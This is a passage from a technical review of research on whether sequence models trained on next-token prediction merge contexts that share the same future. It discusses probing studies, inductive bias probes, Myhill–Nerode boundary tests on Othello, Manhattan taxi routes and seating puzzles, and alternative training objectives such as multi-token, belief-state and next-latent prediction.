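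### Later tokens in the middle layers

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) found an early sign of the same pattern in a language model. They measured how much a single hidden state in GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, reveals about tokens beyond the next one. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model predicts "New" and then "York". The researchers copied the vector at "in" into a run of the same model on an unrelated context. If the second run also produced "New York", the vector must have carried information about the answer.

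The researchers got the best results with an artificial context of ten vectors trained to bring out this information. With it, they recovered the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from the frequencies of word pairs. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers for the later tokens and at the last layer for the next token.

This is weaker evidence than the exclusive-or experiment because Pal and colleagues did not hold the next token fixed. A vector that encodes only "New" already makes "York" easier to guess. They also tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy on the token after next was 95% where the model's confidence was at least 90%, but 26% where it was below 30%, so the method works best where the text is easy to predict. Accuracy for names of several tokens, like "New York", was 44%, slightly lower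 than overall, so the success was not limited to such names. *Before the Choice* (2026) raises the further problem that a trained decoder can learn to reconstruct a property the model never computed.

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, used linear probes to identify the token before the current one from each layer of a 12-layer transformer trained on web text. The probe's loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, so the network lost much of this information in its last two layers, as it formed its next-token prediction.

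The previous token matters for later predictions because models use it to copy earlier text. If a text contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the vector stored at "Curie" can record that "Marie" came before it. At the second "Marie", the model can look up this record and predict "Curie". The record helps little in predicting the token right after the first "Curie".

Kim also built models with two separate parts, one that stores information for later positions and one that reads it to make predictions. In the larger of these models, the previous token stayed readable through the last layer of the storing part. A probe on that part predicted the next token about as badly as simple word-pair statistics, with a loss of 4.8 to 5.4 nats compared with 5.24. A vector can therefore be useful for later predictions but poor for predicting the next token.

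Monea and colleagues argue that storage and prediction compete when one vector has to do both. Their modified transformer gives each token two positions, one for each role. After training on the same text, it lowered the loss by 0.042 to 0.068 nats per token across five model sizes. Some of that gain came from extra computation, but a control with the same extra computation and no separation of roles still had a loss about 0.02 nats higher. This remaining difference would be expected if an ordinary transformer's vectors have to give up some information about later tokens to predict the next one better.

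### Which contexts a network treats alike on a new task

Probes and transplants test whether information is present in a network. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how a trained network uses that information when it learns something new. Suppose a network trained on Othello games is given a few game openings with arbitrary labels. If it organises openings by the board they lead to, a label learned for one opening should carry over to every other opening that leads to the same board, and to no others in particular.

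Their inductive bias probe works as follows:

1. Give every state, such as every Othello board, a random label of 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 contexts with the labels of their states.
3. Record its predictions for contexts outside this set.
4. Repeat with new labels, for 100 small datasets in all, starting from the same trained network each time.

Let m(x) be the fine-tuned network's prediction for context x, and φ(x) the state that x leads to. The probe gives two scores:

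R-IB = P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

R-IB is high if contexts in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB is high if contexts in different states don't get matching predictions too often. The researchers rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative model. R-IB corresponds to merging and D-IB to separation, but both measure the network's behaviour on new tasks rather than its hidden states.

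The Othello test used ten-move openings that were all reorderings of one another, so a network couldn't score well just by noting which squares the players had used. The test covered five architectures, including Mamba and Mamba-2, which have recurrent-style states. For all five, the top-ranked move was legal at least 99% of the time. The last two columns of the table split D-IB by whether two different boards allow the same next moves.

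| Network | R-IB | D-IB | D-IB, same legal moves | D-IB, different legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every network was worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same next moves, and the differences were statistically significant. If players pick legal moves at random, these are exactly the boards with equal next-token probabilities but different futures. So the networks' behavior on a new task fits the next-token version of the conjecture better.

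The networks group boards only partly by their legal moves. A network that grouped them purely this way would score 0 in the "same legal moves" column, but the scores there are around 0.5. This grouping also doesn't explain most of the errors. The overall D-IB is almost identical to the score for boards with different legal moves, so boards with the same legal moves can make up only about 1% of the pairs. The transformer scored just 0.63 on the rest. Boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of those similarities from the effect of the moves.

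Training on Othello also didn't help the transformer treat equal boards alike. Its R-IB was 0.70, compared with 0.71 for the same architecture with random initial weights, and its D-IB fell from 0.84 to 0.62. In the other four architectures, next-token training raised R-IB but lowered D-IB, so the networks treated more openings alike whether or not they led to the same board.

Vafa and colleagues found another sign of next-token grouping when they fine-tuned networks to output the whole board. The predicted board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board.

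They also tested a much simpler world, in which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of five positions. The walker can't move left from position 1 or right from position 5, and it picks among its valid moves at random. Positions 2, 3 and 4 therefore have identical next-token probabilities but different futures. For example, the walker can move left twice in a row from positions 3 and 4, but not from position 2. The transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of positions with the same valid moves and 0.71 for other pairs. The LSTM scored 0.87 and 0.95. Both networks again separated positions less when the valid next moves were the same, but the difference was small, and they mostly kept the three middle positions apart. The transformer was worse at merging contexts that share a position, with an R-IB of 0.48 compared with 0.78 for the LSTM.

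In the third domain, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999. When the researchers fine-tuned it on simple functions of the planets' masses, velocities and positions, it often gave different predictions for nearly identical states and similar predictions for very different ones. They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that matched its outputs. They got a different meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. A simple method with access to the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

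However, Newton's state contains more detail than is needed to predict these sequences. A planet in the simulation has at most about a thousandth of the sun's mass, and its own mass barely affects its path. Two contexts that differ only in that mass have almost the same future, so a network that ignores the difference isn't failing to separate futures. The researchers also tested pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the masses affect both paths, and got nearly the same results. The extra detail in the state is therefore probably not the main reason for the failure.

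### Why readable information may not guide generalisation

The probing results and the fine-tuning results are compatible, because a network can hold a distinction in a form that has little influence on what it learns next. Suppose the hidden states for three Othello openings are

A = (5, 1), B = (5, −1), C = (−5, 1)

The first coordinate depends on the legal next moves and the second on the rest of the board. If we add a new linear output and take one gradient step on A with the label 1, the output for each context changes in proportion to the dot product of its vector with A's. This dot product is 26 for A itself, 24 for B and −24 for C. The network therefore gives B nearly the same prediction as A, even though a linear probe on the second coordinate separates them perfectly.

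This effect should be strong if the new output reads the last layer, as is usual in fine-tuning, because in both the exclusive-or and grid experiments the last stages of the transformer favoured the next-token prediction over the full state. Running the inductive bias probe with an output that reads a middle layer would test this explanation.

Results with more data support the view that the Othello networks hold information about the board. Vafa and colleagues trained them on three questions about the board, such as whether black or white has more pieces. The pre-trained transformer answered that question with 96% accuracy, while one that started from random weights reached 75%. The probe's own scores also depend on the amount of data. The transformer's D-IB rose from 0.36 with ten labelled openings to 0.85 with 500. Given enough examples, the network could use distinctions between boards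 that it did not use when it had only a few.

But R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 over the same range. As the transformer learned to tell more boards apart, it more often gave different predictions for openings that led to the same board. If its hidden states for those openings had been very close together, extra labels would not have separated them so easily.

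## Tests of whether same-state contexts get the same continuations

The inductive bias probe fine-tunes a network before testing it, which may change how the network uses its hidden states. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues had already proposed two tests that require no fine-tuning. One checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two contexts that lead to the same state, such as two routes to one street corner. The other checks whether the network distinguishes the continuations of contexts that lead to different states.

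### The shortest continuations that tell two states apart

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two states of a minimal automaton differ in at least one legal continuation, but that continuation may be long. Suppose a driver can go two blocks east from corner P before reaching the river, but only one block from corner Q. "East" is legal from both corners, while "east, east" is legal only from P. Longer routes that begin with "east, east" are also legal only from P, but they add no new information. Vafa and colleagues therefore keep only the shortest distinguishing continuations, and call this set the Myhill–Nerode boundary:

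boundary(q₁, q₂) = every w that is legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and whose shorter beginnings are all legal from both

A model has a boundary of its own between two contexts s₁ and s₂, with "allowed by the model" in place of "legal". In the main tests, a model allows a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 0.01. Comparing the two boundaries gives three scores:

- Distinction recall is the share of the true boundary that the model allows after s₁ but not after s₂.
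- Distinction precision is the share of the model's boundary that really is legal from q₁ but not from q₂.
- Compression precision applies to two contexts in the same state, where the true boundary is empty. A pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty too, and 0 if it isn't.

Complete boundaries are too large to compute, so the tests use samples. The compression test draws 30 complete continuations from the model after one context, then checks the probability the model assigns to each of their tokens after the other context. The pair fails if any token's probability is below 0.01. More samples can only reveal more failures, so the reported compression scores are upper bounds.

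The version of Connect-4 described earlier shows why longer continuations matter. The model that ignores the board almost always names a legal move, but its distinction recall is 0 for every pair of boards because it allows the same moves after every board. Its compression precision would be perfect for the same reason, so a good compression score means little without a good distinction score.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

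Vafa and colleagues built their main test from records of taxi rides in 2014 and a map with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination, the turns as compass directions, and then an end token. The state is the current intersection and the destination. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest routes, "noisy" shortest routes (the shortest under 50 random sets of traffic delays), and random walks.

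All three networks almost always ranked a legal turn first, and the one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. The table compares these networks on a linear probe for the current intersection, the three boundary scores, and a detour test. In the detour test, each turn the network chose had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn. The score is the share of trips that still followed real streets to the destination.

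| Training routes | Location probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Trips completed with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three networks completed at least 96% of trips without detours. The two trained on shortest routes completed 69% and 52% when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour. The random-walk network still completed 74% when three in four turns were random.

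The random-walk network is the most interesting case for the conjecture because it distinguishes states almost perfectly but fails half of the compression pairs. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token, its compression precision was 1.00. This fits a network that merges contexts with the same possible next tokens, but not one that merges all contexts with the same full future.

However, a compression score of 0.50 can come from very rare disagreements. If each continuation has 80 turns, 30 continuations contain 2,400 tokens. With independent errors, a network would fail half of all pairs if its judgments for the two contexts differed on only one token in about 3,500.

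The score also depends on the threshold. In a smaller run, the random-walk network scored as follows:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network's map is incoherent at every threshold. That conclusion seems too strong at a threshold of 0.0001, where all three scores are fairly high. The networks trained on shortest routes have low distinction scores at all four thresholds.

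Any threshold treats some small differences as failures and ignores some large ones. If a turn has a probability of 0.011 after one route and 0.009 after another, the pair fails, but probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 pass. A graded measure avoids this. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) considers a model that checks the steps of a search, and measures how much its prediction f varies between histories H and H′ that leave the same record T of the current state:

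½ · E[(f(T, H) − f(T, H′))²]

The squared term is 0.000002 for probabilities of 0.011 and 0.009, and 0.32 for 0.9 and 0.1. Applying such a measure to taxi routes could show whether the compression failures come from large disagreements or from small ones near the threshold.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained one transformer on about 20 million artificial games of Othello and another on games from human championships, of which they had about 140,000. On new games, the first network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on both:

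| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |

Detours gave similar results. When random legal moves replaced 10% of the networks' choices, the artificial-game network still completed 97% of games legally, while the championship network completed 5%.

The score of 0.98 is the best behavioural evidence of full-future merging among these tests, but it probably covers mostly early positions. The researchers simulated 1,000 random games and used only boards that at least two games had reached, and random games rarely reach the same board after the first several moves.

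Vafa and colleagues tested chatbots with puzzles about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far leave open. Token probabilities were not available for every model, so the researchers asked each model whether a further statement could be true. Two different sets of statements that led to the same state passed the compression test if the model gave the same answers about five further statements after each set. The accuracy column shows how often the models solved puzzles in which the statements determined every seat.

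| Model | Puzzle accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

(Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 40% on compression, but their own table lists 0.53 for the larger Qwen model.)

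Ordinary mistakes could produce such scores. A model that misjudged 16% of statements at random would give five matching pairs of answers about 21% of the time, the same as GPT-4's score. The puzzles also measure answers given after written reasoning, rather than the probabilities of continuations in text.

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores can't be used to judge current chatbots. Later reruns of these tests, such as those by Zhong and colleagues and by Teoh and colleagues, used taxi routes instead of the puzzles.

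### Legal continuations and probable ones

The state of an automaton determines which continuations are legal, but not how probable each one is. Two contexts in the same state can therefore have different futures in the sense of the conjecture. When they do, a perfect predictor would assign different probabilities to their continuations. If some token's probability fell below 0.01 after only one of the contexts, the predictor would fail the compression test even though its predictions were correct.

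Championship Othello is the clearest example. Two orders of moves may lead to the same board, but one may be a textbook opening and the other the choice of a less experienced player, whose later moves will also be weaker. The history then helps to predict the rest of the game, even though the board alone determines which moves are legal. The test doesn't measure how much the history reveals about the players. One could start to measure this by finding boards that championship players often reached in two different ways and comparing the moves that followed.

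The championship network's score of 0.00 has at least two possible explanations besides style. The test boards came from random games, so the network had to continue from openings that strong players would rarely choose. It also makes many more illegal predictions than the other network. The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether the network merges contexts with the same future.

The objection does not apply to the artificial games. Li and colleagues drew complete games uniformly from the tree of all possible games, so after any opening, every way of finishing the game is equally likely. The possible ways of finishing depend only on the board and whose turn it is, so two openings that lead to the same board with the same player to move have the same future.

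The random walks through Manhattan escape it too, though this takes a short argument. To make a ride, the researchers picked a starting intersection, a length between 3 and 100, and a random street at each step. They then wrote the final intersection at the front of the sequence as the destination. Suppose u is the route so far and w is a continuation that ends at the destination within the length limit. Then

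P(w | u, destination) ∝ Π 1/(number of streets out of each intersection where w makes a turn)

The probability of the route u is a factor in the probability of every complete ride that starts with u, so it cancels when we compare continuations. The probabilities of the continuations then depend only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far. Vafa and colleagues compared routes of equal length, so both contexts in each compression pair have exactly the same future. The random-walk network's score of 0.50 is therefore a real failure to give contexts with the same future the same continuations, though the individual disagreements may be rare or small.

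The score of 0.10 for the network trained on shortest routes mainly reflects how it handles routes unlike those it learned from. The researchers generated the test contexts as random walks, and few random walks are shortest routes. In the training data, two contexts with the same current intersection and destination do have the same future, apart from ties, because any final part of a shortest route is itself a shortest route.

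A further problem with distinction recall is that even a perfect predictor would have low recall on these data. If north and east are both legal but the shortest route goes east, the predictor gives north a probability of zero, and the test counts north as a legal move that it failed to allow.

The objection also applies to the noisy shortest routes, even on their own training data. If a driver avoids a street early in a trip, that is evidence about which of the 50 sets of delays is in force, and therefore about later turns. So two routes to the same intersection can have different futures, as in championship Othello.

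### What the continuations reveal about hidden states

If a network gives different next-token probabilities after two contexts, its last-layer vectors for them must differ. But if a transformer's predictions first differ ten tokens later, its vectors at the end of the two contexts could still be identical at every layer, as in the earlier example with the sequences ACCA and BCCB.

These tests don't establish how close the hidden states are. A model can fail because a small difference between hidden states pushes one token across the threshold, and a network that stores complete routes can pass without placing those states close together.

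Zhong and colleagues trained a next-token network on shortest taxi routes. Its hidden states for routes in the same state had an average cosine similarity of 0.693, but its compression precision was only 0.108. Other training objectives raised the cosine similarity to as much as 0.851, while compression precision rose only to 0.143. Hidden states can therefore become much more similar with little effect on compression precision.

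In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) traced the compression failures inside the random-walk network from the 2024 study. They averaged the hidden states at layer 18 (of 48) for each intersection, then identified a route's current intersection by finding the average that best matched its hidden state. This identified the correct intersection for 99.7% of hidden states in new rides.

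They then examined 146 compression pairs, of which 94 failed. In every pair, including the failures, the hidden states at the end of both routes matched the correct shared intersection. The failures therefore arose later, while the network was following the continuation.

Beckmann and colleagues fixed two 12-move routes to each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination. Compression precision was 0.98 for destinations one to four moves away and 0.17 for those at least 61 moves away. Illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand over the same range. Both routes matched the right intersection in 419 of 420 cases, so the drop in precision came from longer and harder continuations rather than from a worse starting point.

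In the difficult cases, the taxi had already made many moves but was still far from its goal, which almost never happens in the training data. The part of the hidden state that encodes the current intersection became weaker in these cases, and the network sometimes acted as if the taxi were somewhere else. Adding the vector for the correct intersection at layer 11 after every move raised compression precision from 0.52 to 0.69. The weaker encoding of position therefore explains some of the failures, but nearly a third of pairs still failed with the added vector.

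Beckmann and colleagues' measurements change what the taxi results imply about the conjecture. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the network's routes, found streets that could not physically exist, and concluded that the network was far from recovering the real map. The newer measurements suggest that the network represents the intersections accurately but doesn't always use that representation reliably. The compression score combines the accuracy of the representation with how reliably the network uses it.

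Their matching method has the same limit as a linear probe, because it can identify the right intersection even if the hidden states of routes to it are far apart. Beckmann and colleagues found that much of the hidden state beyond the intersection's own direction varied between visits. But those visits often had different destinations, and therefore different futures, so the variation isn't direct evidence against merging.

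Their results on intersections are more informative about the next-token version of the conjecture. They sorted 4,516 intersections into 104 groups, each sharing the same legal moves. For 91% of intersections, the average vector had a higher cosine with its own group's mean than with any other group's. Each mean included the intersection itself, which makes a match somewhat easier. Vectors in the same group were still far from identical, with an average cosine of only 0.23, and the nearest neighbours were typically 48 degrees apart.

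A smaller network developed this grouping early in training, before it could reliably tell intersections apart. The grouping then loosened as the intersections became more distinct. Vafa and colleagues had found a similar bias towards legal next moves in their fine-tuning experiments. Beckmann and colleagues add that the grouping may be useful because a network that mistakes one intersection for another with the same legal moves will still make a legal turn.

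Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) tested compression and distinction in a network's internal activity in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*. Their transformer read a list of operations and wrote the resulting state after each one. For compression, they checked whether the same neurons became active whenever the resulting state was the same, and for distinction, whether different neurons became active when it differed. The network scored nearly 100% on both. But the state was also the next token, and the tokens after it depended on operations not yet applied. The result is evidence that the network treats contexts with the same next token alike, but it doesn't test whether the network merges contexts by their full futures.

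### A bisimulation-style test

A more direct test would add the same tokens to both contexts and compare their hidden states after each token. Contexts with the same full future still have the same future after any such addition, and *AI in a vat* (2025) includes a proof of the corresponding result for systems that respond to actions. If a network merges such contexts, their hidden states should therefore start close together and stay close after every token that can follow.

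The random-walk taxi data would suit this test because they provide pairs with exactly equal futures:

1. Take two routes u and v of equal length that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination.
2. Take a third route x with the same length and destination that leads to a different intersection. All three routes should end with the same turn.
3. Add the same k turns, w, to all three routes, using only turns that are legal for each of them.
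4. Choose a layer and average the distances between hidden states h over many such continuations:

Rₖ = average ‖h(uw) − h(vw)‖ / average ‖h(uw) − h(xw)‖

Rₖ should be close to 0 for every k if a network merges equivalent contexts. If Rₖ is close to 1, routes in the same state are no closer together than routes in different states.

The third route is necessary because adding the same tokens can make any two contexts more alike. Suppose that after one added turn, the distance between the equivalent routes u and v falls from 2 to 1.5, while the distance between u and x falls from 10 to 3. Although u and v are now closer, the ratio R has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, so the network distinguishes equivalent routes from other routes less than before.

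Measuring after each added token matters for a transformer. In the ACCA and BCCB example, a single measurement at the end of AC and BC would wrongly suggest that the network treats them as equivalent, but measuring again after another C would reveal the difference.

Exact equivalence is rare in natural text, so the test there could compare distances between hidden states with a bisimulation metric. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes a form of the metric that compares the states that follow under a fixed policy instead of taking the worst case, so rare continuations count for less. *Bisimulation metric for Model Predictive Control* (2024) provides a precedent from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a network so that distances between its internal vectors match such a metric. That method trains for closeness directly, whereas the conjecture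 is that closeness arises from next-token prediction alone.

No one appears to have published a run of this test on a language model. Beckmann and colleagues' work on the taxi network comes closest. They first showed that the network keeps a running record of its position. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, removing the position information stored at earlier turns reduced the accuracy of reading the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%. Removing the information about the earlier turns themselves left accuracy at 99.0%. The network therefore relies heavily on positions it has already computed, much as a recurrent network relies on its previous state, although a transformer's design doesn't require this.

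They then inserted the vector for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and measured which intersections' vectors became more active. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of the streets tested and among the top five for 93.3%. This is evidence that the network correctly updates a shared representation of each intersection. But the researchers replaced the rest of the context with averages, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the network's representations of two real routes to the same intersection stay close together as the ride continues.

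## Training objectives that look further ahead

Most of the networks discussed so far learned by predicting the next token. If this objective determines which contexts are close together, training on the same data with a different objective should change which ones are. Researchers have trained networks to predict several later tokens, tokens in both directions, or their own next hidden state.

The comparison also matters in practice, because many recent language models learn to predict later tokens as well as the next one. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among them.

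### Predicting several tokens

Multi-token prediction adds K extra outputs, called heads, to the network. At position t, head k predicts the token k + 1 places ahead. With a weight λ for the extra predictions, the loss is

L = L_next + (λ/K) Σₖ L⁽ᵏ⁾,  L⁽ᵏ⁾ = −Σₜ log p⁽ᵏ⁾(xₜ₊ₖ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The extra heads also use the last-layer vector, so this loss, unlike the ordinary one, rewards keeping information about later tokens in it.

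The heads often predict in parallel, and *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) points out that they then model the later tokens as independent of each other given the context. Exact multi-token predictions therefore don't guarantee a belief state, as in the earlier example with D and S.

Joint multi-token prediction avoids this by also giving each head the true tokens between the context and the token it predicts. Teoh and colleagues prove that exact joint predictions of the next k tokens make the hidden state sufficient to predict the whole future, if any two contexts that agree on the next k tokens also agree on everything after them. A k of 2 is enough for the Zero-One-Random process, but k would have to exceed 990 for Connect-4 with 1,000 rows.

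Teoh also found that multi-token training partly teaches a network to anticipate its own later predictions. Let p be a head's prediction for some token, q the model's ordinary prediction for the same token once it has read everything before it, and x the actual token, written as a vector with a single 1. The gradient at the head is then

Wᵀ(p − x) = Wᵀ(p − q) + Wᵀ(q − x)

The term with p − q pulls the head's prediction toward the model's own later prediction. The term with q − x is mostly noise from the particular token that happened to come next. Removing this noise improved next-token prediction at every model size tested, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

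### Predicting in both directions

The Belief State Transformer of Hu and colleagues has two encoders. The forward encoder F reads the start of a sequence, and the backward encoder B reads the end. From the two resulting vectors, the model predicts the token just after the start and the token just before the end:

L = −log p_next(xₜ₊₁ | F(x₁…xₜ), B(xₜ₊ₖ…x_T)) − log p_prev(xₜ₊ₖ₋₁ | F(x₁…xₜ), B(xₜ₊ₖ…x_T))

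Training averages this over many ways of cutting each sequence. If the predictions are exact, F(x₁…xₜ) must contain everything about the context that affects the future. To see why, suppose we start with an empty ending and draw the sequence's last token from p_prev. We then encode that token as the ending, draw the token before it, and continue until the ending meets the context. This generates the rest of the sequence with the right probabilities, by the chain rule applied in reverse, and it uses the context only through F.

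An ordinary transformer does no better than chance at choosing an arm in the path-finding task, but the Belief State Transformer solved all three types of graph in the study. Its performance fell back to chance when Hu and colleagues removed either the backward encoder or the previous-token prediction. Small networks that took one of its hidden states as input could be trained to recover every later step of the path.

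They could also recover more of the graph's description from the vector than from an ordinary transformer. Only the arm that leads to the endpoint matters for the rest of the sequence, so a belief state doesn't need the other arms. To the extent that the vector stores them anyway, graphs that differ only in unused arms have different vectors despite having the same future. This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees only that the vector contains enough information to predict the future.

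On a collection of short children's stories, the original version of the method trained at a fifteenth of the speed of an ordinary transformer and had a higher next-token loss (1.013 compared with 0.929). A version with one shared encoder, trained on 2% of the possible cuts, reached a loss of 0.926 at about a quarter of the transformer's speed.

### Predicting the next hidden state

Next-latent prediction, which Teoh and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a small network g that predicts the transformer's next hidden state from its current one and the next token. In its one-step form, the loss is

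L = L_next + λ₁ · D(hₜ₊₁, g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)) + λ₂ · KL(p(· | hₜ₊₁) ‖ p(· | g(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)))

D measures the error in the predicted vector, and the KL term compares the token probabilities that the actual and predicted vectors give. After training, the transformer works without g.

This loss trains a transformer to have a property that recurrent networks have by design and ordinary transformers lack, which is that the current hidden state and the next token determine the next hidden state. With the sequences ACCA and BCCB, an ordinary transformer could give AC and BC the same last-layer vector. Under the new loss, g would then have to predict the same hidden state after ACC as after BCC, although the next token is A after ACC and B after BCC. If g is exact, hₜ determines the probability of every continuation, because anyone with hₜ can read off the next-token probabilities, choose a token, use g to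 compute hₜ₊₁ and repeat.

The loss does not require merging, however. The one-number state from the earlier example records the whole context, but g could predict each value without error, because it depends only on the previous value and the latest token. The training method doesn't directly reward merging either. It holds hₜ₊₁ fixed as a target, so the gradient trains hₜ to contain whatever helps predict hₜ₊₁ but doesn't train hₜ₊₁ to drop irrelevant details.

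Teoh and colleagues compared four objectives on the random walks through Manhattan. In the detour test, random legal turns replaced 75% of the network's choices.

| Objective | Compression precision | Effective dimensions | Valid trips | Valid trips with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 160 | 97.0% | 85% |
| Multi-token | 0.64 | 58 | 98.1% | 95% |
| Joint multi-token | 0.32 | 216 | 97.1% | 87% |
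| Next hidden state | 0.71 | 53 | 98.7% | 95% |

Next-latent prediction had the best compression score, but the improvement over next-token training was small. Multi-token training cut the number of effective dimensions by almost two thirds without improving compression, so the low dimensionality of next-latent prediction is not good evidence of merging. Teoh and colleagues write that they did not study the structure of the hidden states, and the comparison does not include distinction scores or distances between contexts.

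A stronger hint comes from an experiment in which transformers had to apply a series of rearrangements to five objects and report the order after each one. Two-layer transformers trained on series of 12 rearrangements failed on series of 36, with or without next-latent prediction. But when the researchers ran the small network g on its own, starting from the transformer's first hidden state, it got more than 95% right on the longer series. The parity network also handled long strings once its states had merged, so states may have merged here too. No one has reported whether different series that produce the same order have nearby states.

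On natural text, next-latent prediction made later tokens easier to read from the hidden state. In models trained on children's stories, linear probes for tokens up to 20 places ahead did better with this objective than with any of the others, which is evidence that the hidden states separate contexts with different futures. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on web text, next-token perplexity rose slightly, from 10.52 to 10.83. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* later used the one-step version to train language models on limited data.

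### Does the gradient pull states together?

Zhong and colleagues address distance directly. They analyse a simplified form of training in which the weights barely change, so that a hidden state h moves at the rate

ḣ = −ηKg

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, η is the learning rate, and K is a matrix that describes how changes to the weights move the hidden state. For two nearby states with the same K and a difference of Δ = h₁ − h₂, the squared distance changes at the rate

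d‖Δ‖²/dt = −2η Δᵀ K (g₁ − g₂)

When two contexts have the same next token, training tends to bring their states together. The difference between their gradients is g₁ − g₂ ≈ SΔ, where S is the curvature of the loss and Δ is the difference between the states. When the next tokens differ, the gradients point toward different tokens' vectors and tend to push the states apart. Zhong and colleagues conclude that next-token training pulls together mainly contexts with the same next token. With multi-token training, sharing a token several places ahead also tends to pull the states together, even if the next tokens differ.

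A linear model that learns two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E, illustrates this. When trained only to predict the next step, it learns just the four transitions in the data. Because D leads to E just as C does, training the model to predict two steps ahead as well also strengthens A → D, which never occurs in the data.

Contexts with the same full future have the same next-token distribution, so their next tokens agree on average over many examples. By this argument, ordinary next-token training should pull such contexts together, which favours the conjecture.

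The proof shows that KS has no negative eigenvalues, but this doesn't guarantee that the distance shrinks. For example, let K be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 10, let S have ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and let Δ = (1, −0.5). Then ΔᵀKSΔ is −1.45, so the distance initially grows. ΔᵀSΔ does shrink, and for a softmax output it is about twice the KL divergence between the two predictions. The argument therefore supports converging predictions more firmly than converging states. It also covers only states that are already close, and its formula for the distance leaves out the effect that training on one context has on the other.

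### Pairs that share one later token

To test the argument, Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers to find routes through graphs with 100 nodes. Some graphs had random connections, and others resembled street maps. They then looked for "k-step future equivalent" pairs of contexts, in which the token k places ahead was the same but the next token was different. The table gives the cosine similarity between the last-layer vectors of these pairs on a random graph, minus the average for random pairs.

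| Tokens predicted in training | Same token at k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.022 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.210 | 0.074 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.195 | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.176 | 0.162 | 0.171 |

The similarity rises most when the network has learned to predict the token that the pair shares. This is good evidence that the objective shapes the geometry. These pairs don't generally have equal futures, so the top row is not evidence that next-token training fails to bring equal futures together.

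The definition requires only one observed token to match, which is much weaker than k-step equivalence in the usual sense. Sharing that token doesn't mean that the routes meet, because a token in these experiments is the difference between two node numbers, so "+7" could lead from node 3 to node 10 or from node 50 to node 57. If the network separates contexts by their full futures, most pairs that meet the definition should have different hidden states. The low similarity under next-token training is therefore consistent with the conjecture, and the higher similarity under multi-token training could mean that the network fails to separate contexts with different futures.

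### Pairs at the same node with the same goal

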